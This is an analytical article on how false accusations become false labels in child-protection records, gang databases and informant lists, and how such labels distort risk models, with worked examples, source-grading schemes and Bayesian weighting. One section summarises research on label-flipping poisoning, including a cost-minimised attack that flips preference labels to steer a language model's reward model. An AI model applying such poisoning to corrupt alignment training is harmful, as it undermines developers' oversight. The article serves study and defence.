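Most American child-protection reports do not end in a finding of abuse or neglect. The federal government's *Child Maltreatment 2022* counted about 3.1 million children whose cases agencies investigated or otherwise assessed. Agencies classed about 559,000 of them, or 18 per cent, as victims. The other 82 per cent does not measure lying, because it includes honest suspicions that turned out to be wrong, real abuse that nobody could prove, and families the agency offered help without deciding whether anyone had mistreated the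 child.

Nico Trocmé and Nicholas Bala came closer to measuring lies in *False Allegations of Abuse and Neglect When Parents Separate* (2005). They used a Canadian survey of 7,672 investigations from 1998, in which caseworkers had recorded whether they thought an unsubstantiated report was an honest mistake or deliberately false. More than a third of all the reports were unsubstantiated, but the caseworkers judged only 4 per cent of all reports, or fewer than one in eight of the unsubstantiated ones, to be deliberately false.

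The rate was three times as high, at 12 per cent, when parents were disputing custody or access. Anonymous informants and parents without custody, usually fathers, made deliberately false reports most often. The finding on anonymous informants is one argument for limiting anonymous reporting. Custodial parents, usually mothers, were among the least likely to fabricate a report. Neglect was the most common invented accusation.

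These percentages record caseworkers' opinions, so a lie that convinced the caseworker would have counted as a substantiated report, and an honest mistake might have been recorded as a lie. The survey is also old and covers only Canada. It still gives a better idea of scale than anything available for the immigration tip line, for which nobody has published a comparable figure. Applying the Canadian rates to ICE would be a mistake, because ICE's informants have different motives and some accusations, such as an expired visa, are much easier to get right.

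Even a low rate of deliberately false reports may affect a model if they are concentrated in one group, such as separated parents.

### Gang labels and the cards behind them

In police gang databases, the informant is often a police officer. CalGang, a database shared by police forces across California, held records on more than 150,000 people when the state auditor examined it in 2016. Officers could enter someone who met at least two criteria from a list, such as admitting gang membership, wearing gang clothing or spending time with known members. An accusation from an informant the police considered reliable also counted, as did a corroborated accusation from an untested informant. Much of the information came from field interview cards, on which officers note whom they have stopped and what they observed.

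The auditor checked the records of 100 people from four police agencies. The agencies could not adequately support the decision to include 13 of these people at all. The records listed 563 criteria, of which 131 (23 per cent) lacked support. The audit did not show that anyone had invented the unsupported entries. An officer may have seen exactly what he reported and then lost the paperwork.

Some errors were plainly not malicious. The database listed 42 people whose recorded dates made them less than a year old when police entered them, and 28 of these had supposedly admitted to being gang members. Someone had presumably typed the wrong date. A false claim that a 19-year-old admitted membership is harder to find than these errors because it is plausible.

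In early 2019 a mother received a letter saying that Los Angeles police had identified her son as a gang member. She complained, and a supervisor found discrepancies between the officers' paperwork and their body-camera video. In 2020 prosecutors charged six officers from the department's Metropolitan Division, accusing them of recording false gang information, including claims on field interview cards that people had admitted membership. If the charges were true, a likely motive was to look productive, since the number of gang members an officer stops can be used to measure his work. That would resemble the incentive behind Colombia's false combat kills, though the stakes were far lower.

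The department announced an investigation and in 2020 stopped using CalGang. The state's attorney general then barred other agencies from using the records Los Angeles had entered, roughly a quarter of the database. California's justice department, which had already taken over CalGang under a 2017 law, wrote stricter rules for entries.

Los Angeles police used gang labels of this kind in Operation LASER, a programme that ranked "chronic offenders" by points. A person got five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, having a violent crime on his record and being arrested with a handgun, plus one for each recent contact with police. A card that falsely described a teenager as a gang member could have added six points to his score, one for the stop and five for the label. The points were simply added up, without machine learning. The department ended the programme in 2019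 after criticism from its inspector general. The criminal charges over false records did not establish that any of the disputed cards had raised someone's score.

London's Metropolitan Police built a similar ranking, the Gangs Violence Matrix, which gave people a "harm score" based on police records and intelligence. In 2018 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. The force scrapped it in 2024.

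In both cities, the gang label affected people even without a score. ILRC points out that an unsupported claim of gang membership can seriously damage an immigration case, and that a false label is hard to remove, especially if the person does not know about it. The mother in Los Angeles could complain because California requires police to notify people, or the parents of minors, when adding them to a gang database, but a woman whom an anonymous informant reports to ICE as a gang member gets no such notice.

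## What false accusations do to a trained model

If engineers train a model on false gang labels, the harm can spread to people nobody accused, as it did in the fish dealer's town. The harm is worst when the false labels are all applied to the same kind of people.

Suppose an army has records on 100,000 people and a seed list of 200 suspected militants. One informant falsely accused 20 of them, all from a 500-member clan that disputes his family's grazing land. The other 180 names are correct, and none comes from the clan. So 4 per cent of the clan is on the list (20 of 500), compared with about 0.18 per cent of everyone else (180 of 99,500). A model that can detect clan membership will rate the 480 members the informant did not accuse about 22 times as risky as people outside the clan.

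This can happen even if the records don't mention the clan. If its members live in one valley or mostly phone each other, the model can pick them out from those features alone.

If the informant had accused 20 members of a clan of 5,000, that clan would have looked about twice as risky as everyone else. Accusing 20 people chosen at random from the whole population would have raised the share of any large group that was listed by only about 0.02 percentage points.

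The false labels also push real suspects down the ranking. Suppose 3,000 people outside the clan have phoned a known safe house, and 90 of them are on the list. That 3 per cent rate is a real warning sign, but the clan ranks higher because its rate is 4 per cent. If the army has time to investigate 480 new people, it will investigate the rest of the clan and nobody who phoned the safe house.

Many real models would produce a smaller gap, because engineers often design models to pull estimates for small groups towards the average. If the model treated the clan as though it had 1,000 extra members with the average listing rate of 0.2 per cent, its estimate for the clan would fall to about 1.5 per cent, which is still eight times the figure for everyone else.

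### When random errors leave the ranking intact

Let *p* be the true share of militants among people with certain features. Let *a* be the chance that the list leaves out a militant, and *b* the chance that it includes someone who is not one. The share of these people on the list is then

*s = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p).*

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive this formula in a general form that lets *a* and *b* differ from person to person. In the simpler case of class-dependent noise, *a* is the same for every militant and *b* is the same for everyone else. The formula then becomes

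*s = b + (1 − a − b) × p.*

If *a* + *b* is less than 1, *s* rises whenever *p* rises. Ranking people by the faulty labels therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the truth. If *a* + *b* equals 1, the labels carry no information, and if it is greater than 1, they reverse the order.

Suppose 20 per cent of people in one district and 5 per cent in another are militants, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1 in both. The listed shares are 22 and 13 per cent, so the first district still ranks higher. A threshold of 10 per cent would have separated the districts if the labels were correct, but it now flags both, and the army would have to raise it to 16 per cent. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) notes that this kind of noise changes only the threshold of the best classifier.

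If an informant has enemies in the second district and *b* rises to 0.3 there, that district's listed share becomes 32 per cent, higher than the share in the district with four times as many militants.

The clan's case is similar. Suppose the army has listed one in five of the 900 militants outside the clan, so *a* = 0.8. The value of *b* is 0.04 in the clan, which has no militants, and zero elsewhere. The sum of *a* and *b* is below 1 for everyone, yet the model ranks the clan above a population that contains all the militants. For the ranking to be safe, the error rates must also be the same for everyone in a class, or vary in some harmless way.

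Menon and colleagues identify one case in which the ranking survives. Mistakes are most common about people whose status is hardest to judge and rarer in clear cases, and the difference between the two error rates meets a further condition. This pattern fairly describes the mistakes of many honest analysts, but an informant with a grudge may accuse people whose innocence would be obvious to anyone else who knew them.

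All these results assume plenty of data. In a family of ten, a single random error puts 10 per cent of the members on the list, so even honest mistakes can badly distort the scores of very small groups.

An informant can also distort the ranking without lying. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) studies positive-unlabelled learning, which starts from a list of known cases. If every name on the list is correct, the share of a group that is listed equals the share who are real cases multiplied by the chance that a real case gets listed. Most methods assume that this chance is the same for everyone, but some lists, such as blocklists of malicious websites, contain mostly well-known types. Suppose an informant truthfully names every militant in a rival clan, while the army finds only one in five elsewhere. The clan will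 then look five times as dangerous, compared with everyone else, as it really is.

Kumagai and colleagues correct for such uneven lists with a confidence score for each listed case. Their method still assumes that nobody is on the list by mistake, so it was not designed for false accusations.

### A single false record

Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how much one false record can affect a model's predictions. Tabular foundation models predict the label of a new row by reading the table's labelled rows when they make the prediction, without further training. Alparslan chose up to 50 target rows in each of 30 public datasets and, for each target, replaced one labelled row with an exact copy of the target that carried the wrong label. The tables had between 432 and 2,400 labelled rows.

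That one row reversed 53 per cent of the previously correct predictions in one of these models, TabICL, and 65 per cent in another, TabPFN. Three such rows reversed 94 and 97 per cent, respectively. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the change. Performance on the other rows barely changed.

Alparslan also trained three ordinary models on the same altered tables. One false row reversed 98.7 per cent of predictions in a random forest, 52 per cent in CatBoost (also built from decision trees) and 1.8 per cent in a logistic regression.

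A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data into smaller groups. Scattered errors in the training data do little harm to its accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave randomly chosen training images random wrong labels. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, a logistic regression's accuracy at recognising handwritten digits fell from 90.1 to 83.0 per cent, while the forest's fell from 94.8 to 94.0. On pictures of clothing, a linear support vector machine lost 6 percentage points of accuracy and the forest lost 0.2.

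The way forests are built probably explains both results. Each tree is usually trained on a random resample that includes any given row about 63 per cent of the time, and it keeps splitting until it has separated rows with different labels. Scattered errors affect different trees in different places, so the unaffected trees outvote the affected ones. But the false copy of the target is in most of the trees' samples, and those trees give the target the same label as the copy. A logistic regression fits one set of weights to everybody, so a single row has little effect. An agency that tested its forest only with random errors would be far too confident that it could withstand a lie aimed at one person.

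Alparslan's attacker must know every feature of the target, but an informant doesn't need to, because the army fills in the accused man's phone records and address itself when it adds him to its list. The resulting row matches him exactly but has a false label. Alparslan tested only exact copies, so the experiment is less informative about the man's brother, whose record is only similar.

Correct records can protect a target from a false label. Seventeen targets already had at least one identical row in the table with the correct label, and adding a single false row did not reverse either foundation model's prediction for any of them. A false label may therefore do the most harm to someone whose recorded habits are unlike anyone else's.

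### Relabelling part of a group

Mislabelling part of a small class can make a model misjudge nearly all of it. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84 per cent of the recordings and trucks under 3 per cent. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which was 0.5 per cent of the data but about 26 per cent of the roughly 182 trucks used for training. Averaged over three training runs, the resulting model classified 95.7 per cent of new trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. The equivalent for an informant would be to get some of his own associates recorded as "not a member", so that the model overlooked the rest.

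Dahme also proves a limit on how visible such an attack can be. If it affects only the predictions for trucks, overall accuracy can fall by no more than the share of trucks in the data, because at worst all of those predictions are wrong. Likewise, if the false labels about the clan affected only the predictions for its 500 members, the model's accuracy across 100,000 people would fall by at most half a percentage point. Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a model that cleared everybody would be correct about 99.1 per cent of the time.

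The proof is more convincing than the experiment. If the original model had recognised nearly all the trucks, losing them should have lowered overall accuracy by more than 2 points, but Dahme reports no change. The original model may have recognised few trucks, but the paper does not report how many. A program that called every vehicle a car would have scored about 84 per cent. Dahme also reports relabelling 192 trucks in another run, more than the training data contained. The experiment used one small model and very few trucks, so its 95.7 per cent figure should not be applied to other systems.

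Better evidence comes from data about people. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) used datasets on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending. In each dataset, they changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for some members of one disadvantaged group, much as a false accusation would. They trained a model on the altered labels and tested it on unaltered ones, comparing how often members of each group who deserved a favourable prediction received one.

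Ceccon and colleagues relabelled 20 per cent of the women in the income data who earned more than $50,000 as earning less. By the proportions they give, that is less than 1 per cent of all the labels. The gap between men and women in a logistic regression grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. When they relabelled all the high-earning women, it reached 55 points. Logistic regression, which a single false row barely affected in Alparslan's experiment, was therefore quite sensitive to false labels spread through a large group.

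In COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, the same treatment of Black defendants had no statistically significant effect on the gap. This seems to be because the model could tell who belonged to the group less easily than in the income data. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the remaining features revealed group membership, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The income data scored 0.93 for gender and COMPAS 0.69 for race. When the researchers removed the most revealing features from the income data one at a time, the false labels had less effect on the gap.

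This supports the condition in the clan example that the model must be able to detect who belongs to the clan. The false labels could still do harm if the clan were hidden. In COMPAS, the model also gave fewer favourable predictions to white defendants who deserved them, so the harm spread to people outside the targeted group.

Researchers have also aimed poisoning attacks at much narrower groups. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks on naturally occurring groups and proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop them. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies why some groups are easier to target than others, using attacks on 4,338 groups in American census data, such as middle-aged service workers.

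### The fewest lies that will do

A liar who could choose which labels to falsify would need to falsify fewer of them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many fewer for language models. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, so a dishonest labeller can reverse the choice but cannot rewrite the answers. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

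In the simplest case Kusaka and colleagues analyse, the reward model represents each answer with a fixed number of features. Training then depends on the labels only through one weighted sum for each feature. Two sets of false labels that give the same sums produce the same reward model, so an attacker can search for the smallest set. When comparisons far outnumber features, the attacker has many equivalent sets to choose from.

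The researchers began with an existing attack that made language models give longer answers by reversing 5 per cent of the labels. In a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, their method needed 8 to 13 per cent fewer reversals, depending on the model. In a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, it needed 20 to 30 per cent fewer, but the answers lengthened less than under the original attack. A third dataset had only 3,820 comparisons, fewer than the number of features in some of the models, and there the method did not reduce the number of reversals.

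Even after the largest reduction, the attacker would have to reverse about 5,600 labels. That is far more than one informant could manage, but the attacker was trying to change how a language model answers questions in general, which is a much larger task than raising one clan's scores.

If a risk-scoring model uses only a few features of each person, false labels on people with the same features affect it in the same way. An informant targeting a clan therefore does not have to accuse any particular member, and can choose those least able to defend themselves.

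### Tests that contain the same lies

Engineers usually set aside some labelled cases to test a model before anyone uses it. If those cases include people labelled on the informant's word, the model will score higher when it agrees with him.

Suppose the army sets aside a fifth of its seed list for testing. Of these 40 people, 36 are real militants and 4 are falsely accused members of the clan. The engineers compare two models. The first ignores everything that identifies the clan and flags 27 of the real militants and none of the clan members. The second has learned to suspect the clan. It flags all 4 clan members but only 25 of the real militants, because people from the clan displace some militants near the top of its ranking. Since all 40 people are labelled as militants, the first model appears to have found 27 of 40 (68 per cent) and the second 29 of 40 (73 per cent). The engineers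 would choose the second, although it finds fewer militants and accuses innocent people.

*The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025) reports a similar effect with labelled images. When Cook and Klawa put the same systematic errors into the training data and the data used to check the model, the model still appeared to perform well with up to 25 per cent of the labels wrong. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic, although the paper describes the experiment only briefly and Cook and Klawa work in the data-labelling industry, which benefits when customers worry about labels.

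Fairness tests have the same weakness. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) points out that if the recorded outcome is biased, a model can appear to satisfy a fairness measure only because the measure has inherited the bias. To test whether the army's model was equally accurate for the clan and for everyone else, an auditor would have to decide which clan members were really militants. If he relied on the army's files, as the staff who checked Lavender may have done, he would treat the informant's 20 lies as true.

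A model trained on an informant's accusations has to be tested on labels that do not depend on that informant. A random sample of the original labels contains false ones in about the same proportion, so testing on it does not reveal the errors the model learned from them.

### How flags become new labels

A model's output can also create new labels. Suppose the army gives the police the names of the 480 remaining members of the clan, and the police search all their homes. One person in 20 in the region has an unlicensed rifle. The police find 24 rifles and arrest the owners, and a clerk adds the owners to the list of militants.

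The clan now has 44 listed members, or 8.8 per cent of its people. Nobody searched the rest of the population, where the listed share is still 0.18 per cent, so the next version of the model will rate the clan almost 49 times as risky as everyone else. The police reported truthfully what they found. Even if the army now deleted the informant's 20 names, the 24 arrests would leave the clan at 4.8 per cent, higher than before the searches.

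*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) illustrates the general problem with an example from medicine. Doctors test only some patients for a disease, and the records list every untested patient as healthy. If doctors test one group more readily, the disease will appear more common in that group. In the clan's case, the model's output determines who gets tested.

The loop can stop if the agency also learns from searches that find nothing. The police found no rifle in 456 of the 480 homes. A model trained on these searches as examples of "not a member" would probably lower the clan's scores. But a positive-unlabelled system has no "not a member" label, so it would learn nothing from them.

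Most research on such loops concerns where police patrol. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot-spot policing, an older and simpler method that sends officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some of the simulations the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, whereas in an earlier simulation of Oakland it sent them to poor and minority areas. Such a loop seems to amplify whatever imbalance it starts with.

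Models that rely on reports from the public instead of on what officers discover can still misjudge where crime happens. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and others that used only crimes reported by victims. The models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the true level of crime.

Evidence from real policing is more mixed. Semsar and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which software chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts on others. It found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two. But the trial did not examine where the software would send officers after years of retraining on the arrests they made, when a loop would do the most damage. None of these studies involved informants' lies or scores for individuals, so they show only that this part of the process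 can happen.

### What an informant cannot do

The attackers in most of these experiments could do things an informant cannot. Dahme's could edit the label files, Alparslan's could overwrite existing rows, and Kusaka and colleagues' had the whole labelled dataset. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists people who might change labels without touching other data, such as an employee of a data supplier, a hired online labeller or someone who tampers with labelling software. All of them work inside the process that produces the labels. An informant can only make an accusation and hope it becomes a label. He may never learn whether it did, so he can't adjust his next lie to the model's response.

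The informant also cannot choose what else is in the data. Apart from the changes they made on purpose, the researchers mostly treated their labels as correct. An army's list will already contain many errors, which might weaken the effect of the informant's lies or add to it. None of these experiments used records of who phones whom. When a model uses such records, one false name can raise the scores of all the accused person's contacts.

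Seed lists can be far shorter than the datasets in these experiments, so each false name has more influence on the model, and the informant's task is easier in this respect.

The largest difference from the experiments, where every false label went into the training data, is that people first decide which of the informant's accusations to believe. If the army believes only one accusation in four, the informant has to accuse 80 of the clan's 500 members to get 20 of them listed, and an officer who reads 80 reports about one clan from one man may become suspicious.

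## Grading sources and weighing their reports

Someone has usually decided how far to believe an accusation before it reaches a model. Intelligence officers record that decision through source grading, rating the source's reliability and the report's credibility separately. The best-known scheme, the Admiralty Code, combines a letter for the source with a number for the report. British naval intelligence developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it.

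| Grade | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubts about the source, who has always been reliable |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; right most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts; has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Serious doubts; has given valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Untrustworthy, with a history of invalid information |
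| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement, as with a new source |
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed, fairly logical, agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed, possible but not logical, nothing else on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Illogical, and other information contradicts it |
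| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

F and 6 mean only that the officer has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the worst grades. An engineer who converted the letters into numbers from 1 to 6 would make every first-time informant look worse than a known liar.

Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, because a good source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. The rule also offers some protection against sources who build trust before lying, since a long record of accurate reports should not be enough to get the next one rated "probably true".

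### How British police grade intelligence

British police use a different scheme, described in the College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report*. It has three grades for the source: 1 for reliable, 2 for untested and 3 for not reliable. To earn a 1, a source must be competent and have a good record. Five letters then describe the information:

- A, the source knows it directly, for example from having seen it;
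- B, the source knows it indirectly, but separate intelligence corroborates it;
- C, someone else told the source;
- D, the police cannot assess it, as with many anonymous tips;
- E, the police suspect that it is false.

Two further codes show whether other agencies may use the report freely or only under conditions.

The police letters A to D mostly record how the source came to know something, whereas NATO's numbers record how likely the information is to be true. A man who falsely claims he watched his rival unload cocaine gets an A unless the officer suspects a lie, while an honest neighbour who overheard people discussing it gets a C. A liar can therefore improve his grade by claiming to have been there. But a first-hand story is easier to test, because the officer can ask where the source was standing and who else was present.

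### No separate place for a grudge

Neither scheme has a separate field for what the source gains or loses if the agency acts. Assessors can still take motive into account when they grade the source. Under the Admiralty Code, doubts about a source's trustworthiness lower the letter grade, and the College of Policing lists motive among the possible reasons for grading a source "not reliable". But the grade combines motive with everything else, so a reader can't tell from a D alone whether the source is forgetful, often drunk, or suing the man he has accused.

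The grade also describes the source in general, while a stake usually concerns one person. A shopkeeper may report accurately on everyone in the district except the mechanic who owes him money. If his handler lowers his grade to D because of the debt, the police will discount his accurate reports too. If the handler leaves the grade at B, they will trust his report on the mechanic, which they should doubt.

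British police staff record their reasons for doubting a source in a risk assessment that must stay inside the intelligence unit, and they must keep anything that could identify the source out of the report's text. These rules protect informants from reprisals, but another agency that trains a model on the reports will see at most a grade of 3. It won't learn, for example, that the source was the accused man's former business partner.

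Icard's proposal comes closer to recording motive. As Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe it, the Admiralty Code would be replaced with a grid that classes the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false. This separates lying from carelessness, but an officer seldom knows whether a source is honest. A field for known disputes between the source and the man he accused would be easier to fill in correctly, because land records or a court file may show such a dispute.

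### What officers do with the grades

Officers often fail to keep the two grades apart. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises a study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had both grades. Of those that did, 87 per cent had matching grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74 per cent were graded B2.

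Some matching between the two grades is natural, since good sources should produce more true reports. But when three-quarters of the fully graded reports share the same pair of grades, the grades do little to distinguish them. The officer who grades a report may later have to answer for it. Irwin and Mandel (2019), who criticised the scheme's criteria as imprecise, suggest that B2 is a comfortable choice because it presents a report as valuable without sounding overconfident.

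Training did not solve the problem. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's official answer about 15 per cent of the time when grading the source and 49 per cent when grading the report. Giving them a flow chart of simple questions did not improve their grading.

Samet tested how officers interpret grades that someone else has assigned. He gave written tasks to 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course. In one task, he showed them only one of a report's two grades and asked how likely each possible value of the other grade was. Ten captains treated the two grades as independent, as the army manual implied they were. The other 27 expected the grades to match.

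In another task, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and estimated the chance of an attack for each pair of grades. These were their average answers, in per cent:

| Report | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed) | 96 | 92 | 87 | 81 | 75 |
| 2 (probably true) | 86 | 81 | 74 | 64 | 56 |
| 3 (possibly true) | 74 | 67 | 60 | 48 | 40 |
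| 4 (doubtful) | 55 | 48 | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| 5 (improbable) | 38 | 31 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

The number for the report's credibility mattered about twice as much as the letter for the source's reliability. A "confirmed" report from an unreliable source seemed about as believable as a "possibly true" report from a completely reliable one. A bad letter therefore does little to discredit an interested informant who can get a friend to repeat his story.

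The captains' estimates varied widely around the averages. When they saw only the words "fairly reliable" or "possibly true", their estimates ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. They agreed much more on the order of the grades. Samet compared every pair of captains and found an average rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

More recent experiments partly support these findings. Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public to rate imaginary pieces of information from their grades alone. Better letters and better numbers both raised the ratings. Unlike Samet, the researchers found little sign that the number counted for more when people judged accuracy. The analysts considered E1 information more likely to be accurate than A5, but the analysts' other comparisons showed no clear difference, and the public's showed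 none. When judging how trustworthy the information was, people mostly gave more weight to the source.

Kelly and colleagues also re-examined a 2023 finding that people judge mismatched grades such as A5 less consistently than matched ones. The pattern disappeared when they scored consistency differently, and they consider the question open. Participants in these experiments saw no reports, so they could not notice an informant's grudge. Their position was unlike an analyst's in normal work, but quite like that of an engineer who receives a table of names and grades.

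Samet wanted to replace the two grades with a single probability that the report was true, based on everything known about it. Irwin and Mandel proposed a list of questions for analysts to ask routinely when they evaluate information. A question about what the source stands to gain would fit easily on such a list.

### From a report to a probability

To estimate the probability that an accused person is guilty, an agency needs to know the base rate of guilt, how likely the source is to accuse a guilty person, and how likely he is to accuse an innocent one. Dividing his probability of accusing a guilty person by his probability of accusing an innocent one gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the accusation is if it is true than if it is false.

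The town with the smuggling ring has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are smugglers. Suppose a barman who has no quarrel with anyone names 60 per cent of the smugglers and 2 per cent of everyone else, so his likelihood ratio is 30 (60 divided by 2). He names 60 smugglers and 198 innocent people, so a person he names has a 23 per cent chance of being a smuggler (60 out of 258).

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting people. It multiplies the odds before the report by the likelihood ratio:

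*odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.*

The odds that a randomly chosen adult is a smuggler are 1 to 99. After the barman's accusation they are 30 to 99, which is a probability of 30 in 129, or 23 per cent, as before.

An informant with many enemies might also name 60 per cent of the smugglers, along with 20 per cent of everyone else. His likelihood ratio is only 3, so his accusation raises the probability that someone is a smuggler from 1 per cent to 2.9 per cent. He has named as many real smugglers as the barman, but also 1,980 innocent people.

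The ratio can also differ from one accusation to the next. Suppose the barman has one enemy, a customer who ran off without paying, and would accuse that customer of smuggling whether or not it was true. The ratio for that accusation is 1, so it should leave the probability that the customer is a smuggler at 1 per cent. If the police apply the barman's usual ratio, they will put the probability at 23 per cent.

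An accusation that goes against the informant's interests can be stronger evidence than usual. Perhaps the barman would name a cousin who was a smuggler only 30 per cent of the time, but would name an innocent cousin only once in 1,000. He is then 300 times as likely to name a guilty cousin as an innocent one, and the cousin he names has a 75 per cent chance of being a smuggler. A single grade for the barman would not show that his accusation of the cousin is stronger evidence than his accusation of the customer.

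An engineer should not copy the captains' percentages into a risk model, because the probability that a grade justifies depends on the base rate. On average, the captains gave a B2 report an 81 per cent chance of being true. To reach 81 per cent in the town, a source who names 60 of the smugglers could name only about 14 of the 9,900 innocent adults. The captains may still have been right, because an attack on a military camp may be quite likely before anyone reports it. If the chance was already 50 per cent, a likelihood ratio of just over 4 would be enough to raise it to 81 per cent.

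### When one source counts as two

Corroboration is support from a source that did not depend on the first. Suppose a harbour guard is as accurate as the barman and forms his opinions independently. The barman named 258 people, 60 of them smugglers. The guard also names 36 of those smugglers but only about 4 of the 198 innocent people, so someone whom both men name has a 90 per cent chance of being a smuggler.

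If the guard only repeats what the barman told him, he will name all 258, and the probability stays at 23 per cent. Counting his report as a second source would be circular reporting, in which one person's claim arrives by another route and looks like new evidence. If a third person also repeated the claim, and the police treated all three as independent sources of the same quality, they would calculate a probability of 99.6 per cent from the barman's word alone.

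The police may not know whether the guard has been talking to the barman. If the chance of this is one in two, the probability that someone both men name is a smuggler is only 32 per cent, well below the midpoint between 23 and 90. The guard would confirm about 48 of the smugglers and 101 of the innocent people, because whenever he repeats the barman he repeats the mistakes too. Even a one-in-ten chance that he is repeating the barman lowers the probability from 90 to 62 per cent, so most of the value of a second source depends on being nearly certain that it is independent.

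The Admiralty Code and the British police scheme both require corroboration to come from an independent source. The College of Policing tells staff to make sure that corroborating information does not share an original source with the report it supports. But its rules for protecting informants can make this hard for anyone else to check. Staff file separate reports when one source talks about different matters, and may also split up information about a single matter if disclosing it together could expose the source. Each report has its own reference number, and its text does not identify the source. The intelligence unit can trace each report to its origin, but to an outside agency, two reports from one source may look like agreement between two people.

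A code showing only whether two reports came from the same source would let outsiders avoid this mistake. But someone who saw enough reports with the same code might work out who supplied them. The code would also miss the case of the guard and the barman, because they are two different people.

### Training on probabilities

If an engineer can only use the labels "member" and "not a member", many of the people the barman named will be labelled wrongly. Labelling all 258 as members makes 198 of the labels false. If the engineer instead labels them all as non-members because fewer than half (23 per cent) are smugglers, the labels for those 60 smugglers are false.

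The engineer can avoid this choice by using probabilities. Each accused person goes into the training data twice, once as a member with a weight of 0.23 and once as a non-member with a weight of 0.77. In the simple classifier from the town, a group's score is then the average of the probabilities for the people in it. With more complicated models, the engineer can apply the same weights when measuring how far the predictions are from the labels.

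The method would have limited the damage from the fish dealer's twelve accusations. The drivers he accused belonged to a group with 40 other labelled people, 10 of them members. The score that each treatment gives the group is:

| How the police treat the twelve accusations | Label for each driver | Group's score |
|---|---|---|
| As certain | 1 | 0.42 |
| As reports from an ordinary source (ratio 30) | 0.23 | 0.25 |
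| As reports from an interested source (ratio 3) | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| As three independent reports from ordinary sources | 0.996 | 0.42 |

Because the threshold is 0.4, weighting keeps the police from flagging the other people in the group. But that protection is lost if the police hear the dealer's story again by two more routes and count it three times.

The police must also choose the starting probability carefully. The table uses the town's base rate of 1 per cent. If they instead used the model's earlier score of 0.25 for the group, a single report from an ordinary source would raise each driver's probability of being a smuggler to 91 per cent. That score came from a set of labelled people in which smugglers were far more common than in the town, and using it would let the model's earlier output influence its next labels.

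Weighting reports has no effect if they all get the same weight. If officers had graded all 200 names on the army's list B2, the most common pair of grades in the field exercise, the engineer would have given every name the same weight. The clan with 20 falsely accused members would still have looked 22 times as risky as everyone else.

### The missing error rates

The main objection to this calculation is that agencies rarely know how often a source names innocent people, and the result depends heavily on that rate. If the barman names 1 per cent of innocent people instead of 2 per cent, someone he accuses has a 38 per cent chance of being guilty. If he names 5 per cent, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

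Measuring the rate directly would be difficult. The police would need a group of people they knew to be innocent and a way of finding out which of them the barman would accuse. He would name four of 200 such people on average, but he could easily name two or six by chance, so the police could not tell a rate of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent.

Agencies are more likely to know what share of a source's past accusations proved correct. If the next case resembles the earlier ones, that share can serve as the probability that the new accusation is correct, without the two separate rates. But the share depends on where the source has worked. In a district where 10 per cent of people are smugglers, 77 per cent of the barman's accusations would be correct. A handler who applied that figure to the town, where only 23 per cent would be correct, would trust him far too much. The record also depends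 on who checked the accusations, and a squad that needs to justify its raids is a poor judge. Even an accurate record may come entirely from cases in which the source had nothing to gain.

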